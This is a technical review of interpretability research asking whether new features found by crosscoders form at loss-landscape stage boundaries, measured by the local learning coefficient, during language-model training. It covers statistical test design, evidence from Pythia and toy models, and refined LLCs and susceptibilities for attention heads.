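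A loss-landscape scan that uses less compute can help researchers choose which checkpoints to give the crosscoder. They could estimate the LLC every 0.05 decades with four chains of 200 steps, a fifth as many chains as Hoogland and colleagues used for their main run. For a run as long as Pythia's, this would take 64 checkpoints and 51,200 sampling steps, about a third of the run's 143,000 training steps. The estimates would be noisier, and the scan could miss a dip as small as the one in stage LM3.

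Adding checkpoints only near the suspected boundaries would bias the test. A birth curve has more random peaks where checkpoints are dense, so peaks would appear at the boundaries even if births had nothing to do with them. Researchers could avoid this by placing equally dense groups of checkpoints at control points away from any boundary. With 32 checkpoints, 16 might cover the run evenly, eight might surround the boundaries and eight the control points. No published crosscoder study has included either the scan or the control points.

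### Bursts at boundaries and bursts between them

The LLC curve levels off at each stage boundary, so the LLC changes fastest somewhere between boundaries. If forming features raises the LLC, feature births should be most frequent in the middle of a stage and least frequent at its ends. Stage LM2, for example, lasts from step 900 to step 6,500, and its midpoint on a log scale is near step 2,400, 0.43 decades from either boundary. A burst there would fail any strict test of closeness to a boundary, even though it might coincide with the steepest part of the LLC curve.

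A burst close to a boundary would fit a different account, in which new features start to form as soon as the previous stage ends. Bursts should occur in different places under the two accounts, so the protocol should compare them with the boundaries in one test and with the steps at which the LLC changes fastest in another. Running two tests doubles the opportunities for a false positive, which can be corrected by requiring a significance level of 2.5% from each instead of 5%. For both tests, the control points from the previous step can be the midpoints of the stages.

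Stages in which the LLC falls need a separate prediction. If a fall means that the model is simplifying something, features should disappear during LM3, and few should form. Without a separate prediction, the lack of a burst in LM3 would count against the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis may predict it.

### Defining a coincidence

The basic quantity is the lag between a burst and a boundary:

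lag = log₁₀(step of burst) − log₁₀(step of boundary)

A positive lag means the burst came after the boundary. A lag of 0.1 means the burst came at 1.26 times the boundary's step, whether the boundary is at step 900 or step 17,000. A fixed window of 500 steps on a linear axis would be about 56% of the boundary's step in the first case and 3% in the second.

A burst coincides with a boundary if the lag between them lies within a window chosen in advance. Such margins are standard in change-point research because the exact position of a change is usually ambiguous. A fair minimum for the window is the combined error of the two dates, which can be estimated in the pilot run by repeating the SGLD chains and the crosscoder training. If the hypothesis is that features form just after a boundary, the window should extend further after the boundary than before it. *CHASM* (2026), which studies the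 detection of changes as data arrive, similarly sets separate margins before and after each true change, and it records early and late detections as different kinds of error.

Each boundary should match at most one burst, and vice versa. Van den Burg and Williams impose a similar rule on detected changes, since otherwise several detections near one change would all count as successes. They also add the first time step to the lists of actual and detected changes, which avoids dividing by zero when a method finds nothing. Doing that here would be a mistake, because the start of training would count as a match in every run.

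The share of bursts with a boundary nearby and the share of boundaries with a burst nearby together summarise the result. These two rates can differ. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) compared 3,468 floods with 1,152 epidemics and found that a flood in the same country had preceded about 20% of epidemics within a month, while an epidemic followed only about 7% of floods. Similarly, if a birth curve has many bursts, every boundary could have a burst nearby even though most bursts are far from any boundary.

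### How often chance produces a match

The small language model has four stage boundaries, at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Suppose a window extends 0.1 decades on either side of each boundary. The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are only 0.12 decades apart, so their windows overlap and together cover 0.32 decades. The other two windows cover 0.2 decades each, for a total of about 0.72. Training from step 100 to step 50,000 spans 2.70 decades, so the windows cover about 27% of the range.

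A burst at a random position on the log scale thus has a 27% chance of falling in one of the windows. Three random bursts all do so with probability 0.27³, or about 2%, and at least two of the three do so about 17% of the time. The rule of one burst per boundary lowers these figures to about 0.8% and 14%, because it counts two bursts in the same window as one match. Matches between two bursts and two boundaries are therefore weak evidence, even if they look striking on a plot.

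The choice of window can change the conclusion. Suppose the bursts were at steps 1,050, 7,400 and 11,800. These dates are invented for the example, since nobody has measured bursts in this model. Using the simpler rule, in which any burst inside a window counts, the result depends on the window as follows:

| Window around each boundary | Share of log range covered | Bursts inside | Chance of at least as many |
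|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 decades either side | 27% | 2 of 3 | 17% |
| 0.15 decades either side | 38% | 3 of 3 | 5% |
| 0.05 before, 0.15 after | 27% | 3 of 3 | 2% |

The same three bursts can look like noise or like a significant result, depending on the window. Trying all three windows and reporting only the last would mislead the reader, even though there is a sensible reason to extend the window further after the boundary. When boundaries are close together, it can also be unclear which one a burst belongs to. The burst at step 7,400 comes 0.06 decades after the boundary at 6,500 and 0.06 decades before the one at 8,500, so even the sign of its lag is uncertain.

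The chance of a match also depends on the range of steps. With the symmetric window of 0.1 decades, starting the range at step 10 instead of step 100 would lower the chance that all three bursts match from 2% to 0.7%, and starting it at step 500 would raise the chance to about 5%. The range should include only the steps at which a burst could have occurred, because a long quiet period at the start makes any coincidence look more significant than it is. In Pythia, few emergent features form before step 1,000.

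Donges and colleagues give a general formula for cases in which both kinds of event occur at random. The probability that a burst has at least one of N boundaries nearby is

1 − (1 − W/T)ᴺ

where W is the width of the window and T is the length of the range. With a W of 0.2, a T of 2.70 and four boundaries, the formula also gives 27%. It is reliable only when there are many events, spaced much more widely than the window. They recommend simulation when there are only a few, which will be the normal situation for a training run.

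More seeds don't necessarily strengthen this evidence, because the runs share their architecture, learning rate and training text. Hoogland and colleagues found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five seeds. If the bursts also recur at the same steps, three matches in each of five runs are roughly one set of three matches repeated five times, and the probability stays near 2%. Treating them as 15 independent matches would give a probability of about two in a billion.

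### Curves that agree because both change early

Random placement is too weak a baseline because feature births and the LLC both change mostly early in training. In the small language model, about 85% of the net rise in the LLC came in the first 13% of the steps. In the study by Stecher and colleagues, about 84% of the feature births they counted in Pythia-160M came before step 1,000. The two models were trained separately, so the two curves cannot be directly connected, but they would still look alike if plotted against the training step.

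Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, repeats a classic example from the statistician Udny Yule, in which the death rate correlated with the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Both drifted over the same decades. Harris also simulated drifting brain signals and an unrelated, drifting measure of behaviour. An ordinary significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Donges and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own results, since floods and epidemics in tropical countries both cluster in the rainy season.

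Correlating the birth rate with the slope of the LLC is not enough, because the two share a trend. Measuring bursts against a local baseline removes part of that trend. A null model, which generates the results that would occur if births and boundaries were unrelated, should account for the rest.

One null model is a circular shift, which slides the birth curve along the log-step axis by a random distance, moves whatever passes the end back to the beginning, and counts the matches again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often an unrelated curve with the same bursts and spacing would match as well as the real one. This is better than placing bursts independently because it keeps clustered bursts together. However, it also moves the busy early period of training to places where it could never occur, so the real curve will tend to match better than the shifted ones whenever the boundaries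 are early too. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts gave false positive rates of up to 100%, and so did removing the trend first.

A linear shift test compares the central part of one curve with equally long parts of the other, shifted by up to N checkpoints in either direction, so the end of a curve never wraps around to the start. Harris proved that the test keeps false positives below the stated rate if one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. A birth curve that is always high early in training is not stationary, and neither is the slope of the LLC, so the guarantee doesn't apply here. The test is still useful as a first check, because an apparent coincidence is not worth pursuing if the curves match no better unshifted than shifted.

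### Swapping boundaries between runs

A better null model takes the boundaries from another seed. Every run has the same general tendency to change early, so swapping boundaries between runs preserves that tendency and breaks only the connection within a run. The procedure would be as follows:

1. For each of the five test runs, measure the average distance on the log scale from each burst to the nearest boundary in the same run.
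2. Add up the five averages.
3. Reassign the boundaries of the five runs in all 120 possible ways, including the original one, and calculate the total each time.
4. Count how many of the 120 totals are at least as small as the original, and divide by 120.

If the original pairing gives the smallest total, its probability under the null hypothesis is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. Harris recommends at least five repetitions for this kind of test. Four runs allow only 24 pairings, so even a perfect result would have a probability of about 4%, above the 2.5% threshold for two tests. Distances work better than counts of matches because counts would often be tied.

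The test can detect a connection only if the boundaries vary enough from seed to seed. Suppose the boundary near step 6,500 varied only between steps 6,200 and 6,800, a range of 0.04 decades, or two checkpoints. Another run's boundary would then match the bursts about as well as the run's own, and a failure to beat the swapped pairings would not show whether features and boundaries are connected. This is a real risk because the stages recur so consistently across seeds.

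Researchers could create more variation by changing a setting between runs, but a change to the learning rate would probably speed up or slow down everything, so bursts and boundaries would move together because both depend on the pace of training. A narrower intervention would be more informative. For instance, researchers could withhold repeated passages from the training text until a step chosen at random for each run, between 2,000 and 20,000. They could then check whether a boundary and a burst of induction features both follow the change.

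Randomly timing the change in the text also permits a stronger test, which Harris calls the pseudosession method. It is the only one of the methods he compares that can show a causal relationship. Researchers draw many alternative dates from the same random procedure and check whether the real date predicts the bursts better than the alternatives do, then repeat the check for the boundaries. Positive results in both checks would show that the change in the text causes both a burst and a boundary, but not that the new features cause the boundary, since the text could affect the two separately.

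### What would count for and against

The protocol should state the criteria before anyone analyses the five test runs. The following are proposals:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Bursts are closer to their own run's boundaries than in all but at most two of the other 119 pairings, with lags of the same sign in at least four runs | For the claim |
| After a randomly timed change in the text, a burst and a boundary both appear, with a consistent lag | For the claim, and the strongest result available |
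| Boundaries differ between runs by clearly more than the dating error, but bursts are no closer to their own | Against the claim |
| The random change moves the bursts but not the boundaries, or the reverse | Against the claim for that kind of feature |
| Bursts match boundaries in every run, but equally well after swapping | Undecided, because both may follow a common schedule |
| Fewer than three bursts, or bursts that appear in only one of two crosscoders | Undecided, because the measurement is too weak |
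| A boundary has no burst, but the crosscoders don't cover every layer | Undecided, because the features may have formed elsewhere |

A negative result also counts against the claim only if there was enough data to detect a real connection. If 80% of bursts truly lie within the window, a run with three bursts would have all three inside it only about half the time, so a single run with a burst outside the window would be a poor reason to reject the hypothesis. Researchers can use the pilot run to simulate connected and unconnected curves and check how often the planned test distinguishes them. If it rarely does, more seeds or a stronger intervention would help more than a finer grid of checkpoints.

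## What existing training runs show about the coincidence

No study has applied both methods to the same language model. The evidence on whether features form at stage boundaries therefore comes from toy networks, whose features are visible in the weights, and from comparisons between separate studies of language models.

### The closest studies to a joint one

Both measurements may already exist for one language model, Pythia-6.9B. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimates the LLC across the training checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and Ge and colleagues tracked features in two models, one of which was Pythia-6.9B. Nobody seems to have plotted the two sets of results together. Anyone comparing them should first check that both come from the same version of the model, because the Pythia suite includes a second series trained on deduplicated text.

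The LLC estimates served instead to explain how far a model can be compressed, for example by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Over a large part of training, the estimated LLC was linearly related to compressibility in bits. This fits the LLC's meaning as the number of extra bits needed for each halving of the tolerated error. At a tolerance of 0.01, each unit of LLC adds about 6.6 bits.

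Compressing a model involves no SGLD sampling, so this agreement is a useful independent check on LLC estimates for models of Pythia's size. However, it doesn't show where the LLC levels off, since two quantities can rise together smoothly through a whole run without any stages.

Two other studies each have half of what a joint test needs. Both use susceptibilities, which measure how the loss landscape around one component of a model responds to a small shift in the data. Every token in a text has a list of susceptibilities, and tokens with similar lists form clusters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M and compared them with SAE features from the larger Pythia-70M. A cluster matched a feature if the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from other clusters. By this rule, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

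So a landscape method and a dictionary method often pick out similar patterns, even in different models. This may partly reflect the text, because any competent model has to handle punctuation, mathematics and code. The comparison also doesn't show when in training the patterns appear. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities through training and finds that they develop very similarly across seeds, but it has no feature dictionary for comparison.

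### Toy models of superposition

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues allow both measurements in a single run. The network compresses a list of feature strengths x into a few dimensions and then reconstructs it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix W is the vector for feature i. A feature forms when its vector grows from almost zero length, so we can use that length the way we would use a crosscoder's decoder norm. Unlike the decoder norm, it can't be distorted by a badly trained dictionary.

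With five features and two dimensions, the network has 15 parameters, ten in W and five offsets. W affects the output only through the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, so rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged. This free direction lowers the maximum LLC from the usual 7.5 to 7.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the loss. They found that arrangements in two dimensions whose arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. Their theory indicates that the LLCs of these polygons determine when the Bayesian posterior switches between them as the number of samples grows. The estimated LLC also jumped when ordinary training switched between arrangements.

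Forming a feature can change how much its offset contributes to the LLC. Suppose the network ignores a feature by giving it an arrow of zero length and a negative offset. The network's output for that feature is then always zero, and small changes to the offset don't affect the loss, so the offset contributes 0 to the LLC under the counting rule. Once the network represents the feature, changing the offset does affect the loss, and the offset can contribute up to 1/2.

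This is the clearest evidence that features and the landscape can change together, but it comes from a favourable setting. Near a polygon, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so it distorts the LLC estimate much less than it would in a language model that is still improving.

An unreviewed forum post reports a less favourable result from training the same kind of network with 20 random seeds. Only five runs were clean, meaning they had the textbook shape of a plateau followed by a jump, and about one in five got permanently stuck in a poor solution. In the clean runs, the LLC at the jump was consistently higher than at randomly chosen points of the same run. With so few runs, the true share of clean runs could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 49%.

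The effective rank of W jumped from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank measures how evenly the arrows use the two dimensions, and it equals 2 for any regular polygon, so the jump probably marks when existing arrows settle into a regular arrangement. The features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, but the LLC signal followed the late rearrangement instead. If language models behaved the same way, a burst of feature births would come well before the stage boundary. The early preparation of the induction heads in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model is similar.

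The post's strongest claim is that drift in the LLC mostly reflects general changes during training, not the formation of particular structures. The author bases this on a network whose features are absent only 30% of the time. That network keeps two features, in perpendicular directions, and never enters superposition, yet its LLC drifted about three times as much during training as the LLC of a network whose features were absent 70% of the time.

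The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. A network without superposition still has to learn its two features, and the LLC should rise as it does. The features are also present 70% of the time rather than 30%, which makes the loss steeper around the weights. Localisation lowers the estimate less in steeper directions, so part of the threefold difference could come from the estimator.

Nobody seems to have replicated these runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Together with the results of Chen and colleagues, the runs suggest that the LLC changes when a toy network switches cleanly between arrangements, but also at other times. A change in the LLC is therefore weak evidence of a new feature, even in a network with 15 weights.

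### Small networks that learn exact tasks

Two further studies measured the LLC alongside what a small network had learned. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples first and only later starts to give correct answers on new ones. It derives exact LLC formulas for networks with a quadratic activation function, which give a true value to compare with estimates. It also shows that the LLC's path during training tracks the emergence of generalisation, but it does not follow the individual features behind generalisation.

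A forum post, *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, tracked the LLC in transformers that learned algorithmic tasks. The LLC fell as the models found more structured solutions, for instance when their attention heads specialised. In the toy model of superposition, representing another feature can raise the LLC. New structure can therefore move the LLC in either direction, so a test that looks for feature births only where the LLC rises would miss some real connections.

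### Steps and tokens in two language models

Hoogland and colleagues' small model matched word-pair statistics best at step 900, its first stage boundary. Most of Pythia's features began to form around step 1,000, once Pythia had learned these statistics too. The two step numbers are nearly equal, but they aren't directly comparable because the steps are very different in size.

The small model trained on 102,400 tokens per step (100 sequences of 1,024 tokens), and Pythia trained on about 2 million (286 billion tokens over 143,000 steps). The table converts the times of three events to tokens. In the last two rows, the small model's times are for attention heads, while Pythia's are for features in the 6.9B model.

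| Event | Small model, steps | Small model, tokens | Pythia, steps | Pythia, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair statistics learned | By 900 | 92 million | By about 1,000 | 2 billion |
| Previous-token structure forms | 6,500–17,000 | 0.67–1.7 billion | 1,000–5,000 | 2–10 billion |
| Induction structure forms | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.7 billion | 10,000–100,000 | 20–200 billion |

Pythia had trained on about 22 times as many tokens when its features began to form as the small model had at its first boundary. In the second row, Pythia's previous-token features came earlier than the small model's previous-token heads when measured in steps, but later when measured in tokens.

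Neither steps nor tokens is clearly the right unit. Early in training, even a small batch gives a fairly accurate gradient, so the extra tokens in Pythia's batches probably add little and steps may be the better measure. But a model can't learn rare patterns until it has seen enough examples, which depends on tokens. Because of this, and because the two models also differ in learning rate, size and vocabulary, no single conversion can line up their whole training runs.

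Events occur in the same order in both models, but they probably would whether or not features form at stage boundaries. Word-pair statistics are the simplest useful thing for a language model to learn, and induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Hoogland and colleagues also note that Olsson and colleagues found a similar progression across models of increasing depth. Models without attention layers learned word pairs, and one-layer models learned skip-trigrams, which are predictions from two earlier tokens that need not be adjacent. Edelman and colleagues saw a similar progression in models that learned sequences generated by simple random rules.

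The similarity does suggest that the small model's first boundary and Pythia's turning point mark comparable events, each at the end of a period in which token frequencies explain most of what the model predicts. If so, Pythia's LLC should plateau somewhere around steps 500 to 1,000, and a crosscoder fitted to the small model should show features forming mostly after step 900. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

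### Events near step 1,000 in Pythia

Comparing studies within the Pythia family removes the difference in batch size. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tested checkpoints of Pythia-1B on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. This interval includes the feature turning point near step 1,000. There was also a smaller inflection at 1 billion tokens, around step 500.

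This overlap is weak evidence because the interval covers about 36% of the log scale between step 10 and the end of training, so an unrelated event could easily fall inside it. The models also differ. Ge and colleagues found the turning point in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B.

The order in which models learn grammar allows a slightly finer comparison. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that Pythia-1B learned some easier cases, such as irregular plural subjects, by 1 billion tokens, and harder ones, such as agreement across a distracting clause, by 4 billion. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns appeared before features for the phrases that can separate a subject from its verb, as in "The teachers near the desk are". A model presumably has to represent the subject's number before it can carry that number past an intervening phrase, so we would expect this order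 even without stages.

Bayazit and colleagues' study is the closest in design to a joint test. They looked for sudden changes in accuracy and in the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints, then trained crosscoders on the checkpoints they selected. Neither signal measures the loss landscape. Choosing checkpoints this way suits their aim of explaining the changes, but they trained no crosscoders on quiet stretches of training, so the study can't show whether features form faster at the selected points than elsewhere.

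They also applied the procedure to OLMo-1B. Its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until 3 trillion. A model's representations can therefore change for a long time with little effect on a particular ability. A stage boundary based on that ability would miss these changes, and the published results don't show whether a boundary based on the LLC would detect them.

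*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) dates an internal change in Pythia-1.4B more narrowly. It treats the passage of activations through the layers as a flow that can be in a "drifting" phase or a "working" phase. At 19 checkpoints, it measures the share of deep-layer activations in the working phase and a number called the inertia coefficient. Both jumped between steps 256 and 512.

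That is earlier than the feature turning point. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, because Pythia-1.4B falls in size between the two models in which Ge and colleagues found the turning point at about the same step. Perhaps the way activations move through the layers changes first and most features form afterwards, which would fit the changes that *Learning to Read Out* found by step 512. But the gap is only one or two checkpoints wide, and crosscoders tend to date features slightly late.

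The same study shows the risk of relying on one signal. At step 0, the untrained model's deep-layer activations also fell in the working phase, so by that measure alone the model would have looked partly trained. But its inertia coefficient still had the value typical of the drifting phase, and the study concludes that the model's flow only happened to pass through the working phase.

### Attention to syntax in a masked language model

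Masked language models learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) studied how these models acquire syntax. According to Hoogland and colleagues' summary, two measures of model complexity spiked when attention patterns that follow syntactic structure emerged.

The first measure, Fisher information, indicates how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. The second, the intrinsic dimension of the model's embeddings, is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud of points they form. A common estimator compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be closer to equal in higher dimensions. The median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d) in d dimensions, or about 1.41 for two dimensions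 and 1.07 for ten.

The structure and the complexity measures come from the same training runs, so this is stronger evidence of a coincidence than any comparison between Hoogland and colleagues' small model and Pythia. It is weaker evidence about the LLC. Fisher information is closely related to the curvature of the loss, which didn't track the LLC in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model. Intrinsic dimension describes the model's representations, not its loss landscape. Attention patterns are also not the features an SAE or crosscoder would find.

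If the LLC spiked in the same way, its slope would be zero at the peak, so Hoogland and colleagues' procedure would place a stage boundary there. The new structure would then form near a boundary instead of in the middle of a stage.

### The evidence side by side

| Study | Signals measured | Same run? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLC and arrangement of features in a toy network | Yes | The two change together |
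| Unreviewed forum post on toy networks | LLC, effective rank and feature emergence | Yes | The LLC follows a late rearrangement, not feature emergence |
| *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* | LLC and generalisation | Yes | Supports a link with ability; no features measured |
| *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* | LLC and specialisation of heads | Yes | The LLC falls as structure forms |
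| Hoogland and colleagues | LLC, abilities and attention heads | Yes | Most stages match a known change; no feature dictionary |
| *Sudden Drops in the Loss* | Syntactic attention and two complexity measures | Yes | They coincide, but neither measure is the LLC |
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity* and Ge and colleagues | LLC; crosscoder features | Both cover Pythia-6.9B, separately | Untested, because nobody has compared the curves |
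| *Towards Spectroscopy* | Susceptibility clusters; SAE features | No, Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M | About half the clusters match, with no evidence on timing |
| Hoogland and colleagues and Ge and colleagues | LLC boundaries; feature formation | No | Same order of events, at very different token counts |
| Bayazit and colleagues and Ge and colleagues | Grammar accuracy; feature formation | No, different Pythia sizes | Compatible, but the interval is too wide to mean much |
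| *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* and Ge and colleagues | Flow of activations; feature formation | No, different Pythia sizes | The flow changes slightly before most features form |

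## What loss-landscape measures can say about which structure formed

Even if stage boundaries coincide with bursts of new features, the LLC alone can't show which features formed, because it gives only one number per checkpoint. Researchers have since found ways to compute landscape measures for one attention head, one kind of text or one token. These measures come much closer to identifying a structure, but a person still has to label it.

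### Why a single number is not enough

Many different structures share the same LLC. For example, w₁² + w₂² and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ both have an LLC of 1, so the LLC doesn't show how many weights matter. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the estimated LLC rose by 8.62 in stage LM4, when the induction heads formed. Even if that estimate were exact, the counting rule would allow about 17 weights that began to enter the loss as squares, about 34 as fourth powers, or a mixture. The LLC also wouldn't show which of the model's 3.36 million weights these were.

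Simultaneous changes can also cancel out in the LLC. Suppose that between two checkpoints a new mechanism forms and 20 idle weights begin to affect the loss quadratically, while an old mechanism fades and 20 other weights stop affecting it. The LLC gains 10 and loses 10, so its curve stays flat even though one mechanism has replaced another. Something similar may have happened in the regression model, where the LLC rose by 149 during stage LR2 as in-context learning developed. Near the end of the stage, the weights that encode the inputs and their positions began to collapse into fewer dimensions, and several attention heads settled into fixed patterns that did not depend on the input. If these simplifications lowered the LLC, as Hoogland and colleagues conjecture for the later loss of normalisation weights, the overall rise hid their effect.

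The LLC also can't show which tokens a structure deals with. Suppose we assigned each token its own code token, replaced every token in the training text with its code, and trained a model on the coded text. The loss landscape would be the same apart from the order of some rows of weights, so the LLC would be the same at matching points. But a feature that used to respond to "cat" would now respond to the code token for "cat".

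We can still use the LLC to identify which structure formed if we have a short list of possible structures and know that each has a different LLC. Toy models of superposition come close to meeting these conditions because Chen and colleagues could analyse their possible arrangements one by one, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

### How the stages got their names

Hoogland and colleagues named the stages of their language model using separate tests, each designed to detect something they already had in mind. For example, the induction score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it is useful only to someone who already knows about induction heads.

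They contrast the LLC with progress measures, which are designed for a particular task, sometimes after researchers have worked out how a similar model solves it. The LLC requires no such knowledge and can detect unexpected changes. But they acknowledge that, after detecting a change, "it remains to interpret the change". In LM5 they could not do this, because none of their tests found a significant change.

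### One component and one kind of text

The best reply to the argument against a single number is to compute many local ones. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same kind of two-layer language model and changed the definition of the LLC in two ways:

1. **Restrict the weights.** Choose a component, such as one attention head, and hold all other weights at their checkpoint values. Then measure how quickly the volume of low-loss settings shrinks among the component's own weights. This gives the weight-refined LLC.
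2. **Change the data.** Compute the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the training mixture. This gives the data-refined LLC.

Researchers can use either change or both. The estimator is the same as before, except that the SGLD chains move only the chosen weights and compute the loss and its gradients on the chosen data.

The refined LLCs of a model's parts don't generally add up to the LLC of the whole. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)², each weight has a refined LLC of 1/2, but the whole also has an LLC of 1/2, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. For w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, each weight has a refined LLC of 0, because the loss stays at zero while the other weight is zero, but the whole has an LLC of 1/4. A refined LLC therefore measures how tightly the loss constrains a component while everything else stays fixed,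 not the component's share of the whole model's LLC.

Changing the data also makes it even less likely that the model is at a minimum of the loss, as the definition assumes. A model trained on mixed text, for example, is unlikely to be at a minimum for code alone. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate, but they expect the order of the heads to be right.

### What the refined LLC showed about attention heads

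Wang and colleagues first sorted the model's 16 heads by behaviour into previous-token heads, current-token heads (which attend mainly to the current token), and induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mostly harms the prediction of multigrams. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four in this study, that may have gaps between the tokens.

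They then estimated the weight-refined LLC of every head throughout training. The curves were similar at first and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads into the same groups as the behavioural tests. In the second layer, heads with higher values had memorised more multigrams, while heads with lower values tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets.

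This is good evidence that the loss landscape contains information about what heads do. Wang and colleagues say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently without seeing how the values developed, which is the reason to use whole curves. But only the behavioural tests made it possible to name the groups. In a model whose heads nobody had studied, the same curves would show which heads develop alike and which have simpler jobs, but not what those jobs are.

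Measuring the LLC on different data gives more specific information. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (heads 6 and 7 of the second layer, counting from zero), had nearly the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training. On code, however, the value for 1:6 was significantly higher, which suggested that it had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing each head and finding where the model's predictions worsened most. The passages that depended on 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters. Measuring the LLC led to a correct prediction about the head's function, but only because the researchers chose to measure it on code.

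### A circuit that nobody had identified

The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a structure that nobody had described in this model. They suspected that heads in different layers start to cooperate on complicated multigrams around stage LM3, and that this displaces simpler multigrams learned earlier. To test this, they needed data that contained only simple patterns, so they used the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can't learn anything that requires two layers of heads.

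On this simplified data, the heads' refined LLCs first followed those on ordinary text, then became lower around LM3. Some of the largest relative drops were easy to explain, because they occurred in heads that had taken on new functions as previous-token or induction heads. The first-layer multigram heads also had a large drop, which was surprising because removing them had harmed multigram prediction throughout training. Perhaps these heads were dropping some simple multigrams in order to pass information to the second layer.

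Three further checks supported this explanation:

- Removing head 0:7 at step 8,500 affected a different set of multigrams from the one it affected at the end of training, when it mainly affected brackets.
- Head 1:5 in the second layer matches brackets. When the researchers disrupted only the information that it received from the first-layer multigram heads, its predictions got worse for nested brackets. For brackets that weren't nested, the effect was small by the end of training.
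- A score for how much second-layer heads read from the directions that first-layer heads write to rose during LM4 for the multigram heads in both layers.

Researchers could hardly have started this investigation from the whole-model LLC, which has no separate value for each head. The refined LLC led them to the question, but they answered it by removing heads, redirecting information between them, and reading the affected passages.

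The results also suggest that the model was still reorganising itself in LM5, after the original tests stopped finding anything. In that stage, the second-layer heads' refined LLCs on the simplified data started to fall too, and some multigrams moved from the first layer to the second between step 8,500 and the end of training. Some of this change probably happened in LM4, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the rise in the LLC in LM5.

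### Susceptibilities

The data-refined LLC depends on a researcher's choice of data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) largely removes the need for this choice by measuring how each component responds to every token. The idea comes from physics, where a material's susceptibility is its response to a small external field. For a neural network, a small change in the data takes the place of the field.

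Suppose we replace a fraction h of the training text with text of another kind, such as legal documents. Let φ be the rise in the average loss when only one component's weights move away from the checkpoint, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the weights that the SGLD sampler visits. The susceptibility of the component is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, evaluated at h = 0

The average ⟨φ⟩ equals the component's refined LLC up to a factor of nβ. A susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which the refined LLC changes as the new text becomes more common.

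Measuring this directly would take a new round of sampling for each kind of text, but a shortcut makes that unnecessary. Adding the new text makes the sampler avoid weights with a high loss on it. If those weights also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Working out the derivative gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where Cov is the covariance across the sampled weights, and ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the ordinary text. The samples from the ordinary landscape are enough. The new text can even be a single token in its context, which gives a per-token susceptibility.

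For example, suppose three samples of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For the same samples, the loss on one token exceeds the average loss by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The covariance is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Changes to the head that raise the average loss raise the loss on this token even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the token's loss exceeded the average by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 instead, the susceptibility would be +0.013, and the head would seem to work against the token, which they call "suppression". In practice, they first subtract each head's average susceptibility over all tokens, so the signs are relative to that average.

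### Finding the induction circuit without looking for it

The model has 16 heads, so each token in context has 16 susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues computed these for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and applied PCA to each layer separately. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mainly contrasted the beginnings of words with the ends.

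The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it separated the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the induction heads from all the others. It contrasted word endings most strongly with induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens is repeated. The same kinds of heads stood out in all four seeds, though each seed had its own set of induction heads. This replication matters because a component that explains so little variance could easily be noise in a single model.

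The third component was related to closing brackets. Three of the five heads with positive values were already known to match brackets, but the role of another was unclear.

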